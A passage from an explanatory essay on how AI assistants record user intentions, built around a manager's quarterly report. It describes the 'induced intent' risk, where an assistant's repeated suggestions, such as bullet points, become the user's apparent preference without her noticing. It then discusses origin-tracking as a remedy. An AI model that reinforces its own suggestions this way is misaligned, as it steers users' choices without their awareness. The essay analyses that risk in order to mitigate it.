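Letting old entries fade helps with wishes like that, but it would also erase the rule about the figures, which the manager wants to keep indefinitely. Ram and colleagues suggest letting users mark an intention as provisional, or commit to some parts of it and leave others open. When the manager makes a correction, the assistant could ask, "Just this time, or every quarter?" Answering takes her a few seconds, and she knows the answer then better than the assistant could infer it later from her behaviour.

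### Whose idea was it?

Suppose the assistant suggests opening the report with bullet points, and the manager accepts because she is in a hurry. The assistant saves "prefers bullet points" and uses them again in January. By April she may think she has always opened the report this way. Ram and colleagues call this an *induced intent*, meaning that the user comes to believe the system's suggestion was their own idea. They raise it as a risk of repeated suggestions but don't measure how often it happens.

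The assistant treats her acceptance of the bullet points as evidence that she likes them, then suggests them more often. Her apparent preference could keep growing stronger without her ever having considered an alternative. The experts in the Lumière study similarly took people's compliance as proof that they had guessed right. If the bullet points make the report clearer, it arguably hardly matters who thought of them first, since people often adopt ideas from colleagues and forget where they got them.

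The remedy that Ram and colleagues propose is to record who originated each part of an intent. They found that few systems do this. An exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks who filled in each part as the user and the system build it up together. The assumption ledger described earlier would already separate the manager's instructions from the assistant's guesses. A record of origin would also mark the suggestions she had accepted:

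> Open with bullet points: the assistant suggested this and you accepted

The assistant could then count an accepted suggestion as weaker evidence than an unprompted request. But if she rewrites the assistant's bullet points until they suit her, a single label would hide that the result came partly from each of them. The list would also help her only if she looked at it. If she did, she could see that she had never asked for bullet points, and try a report without them.
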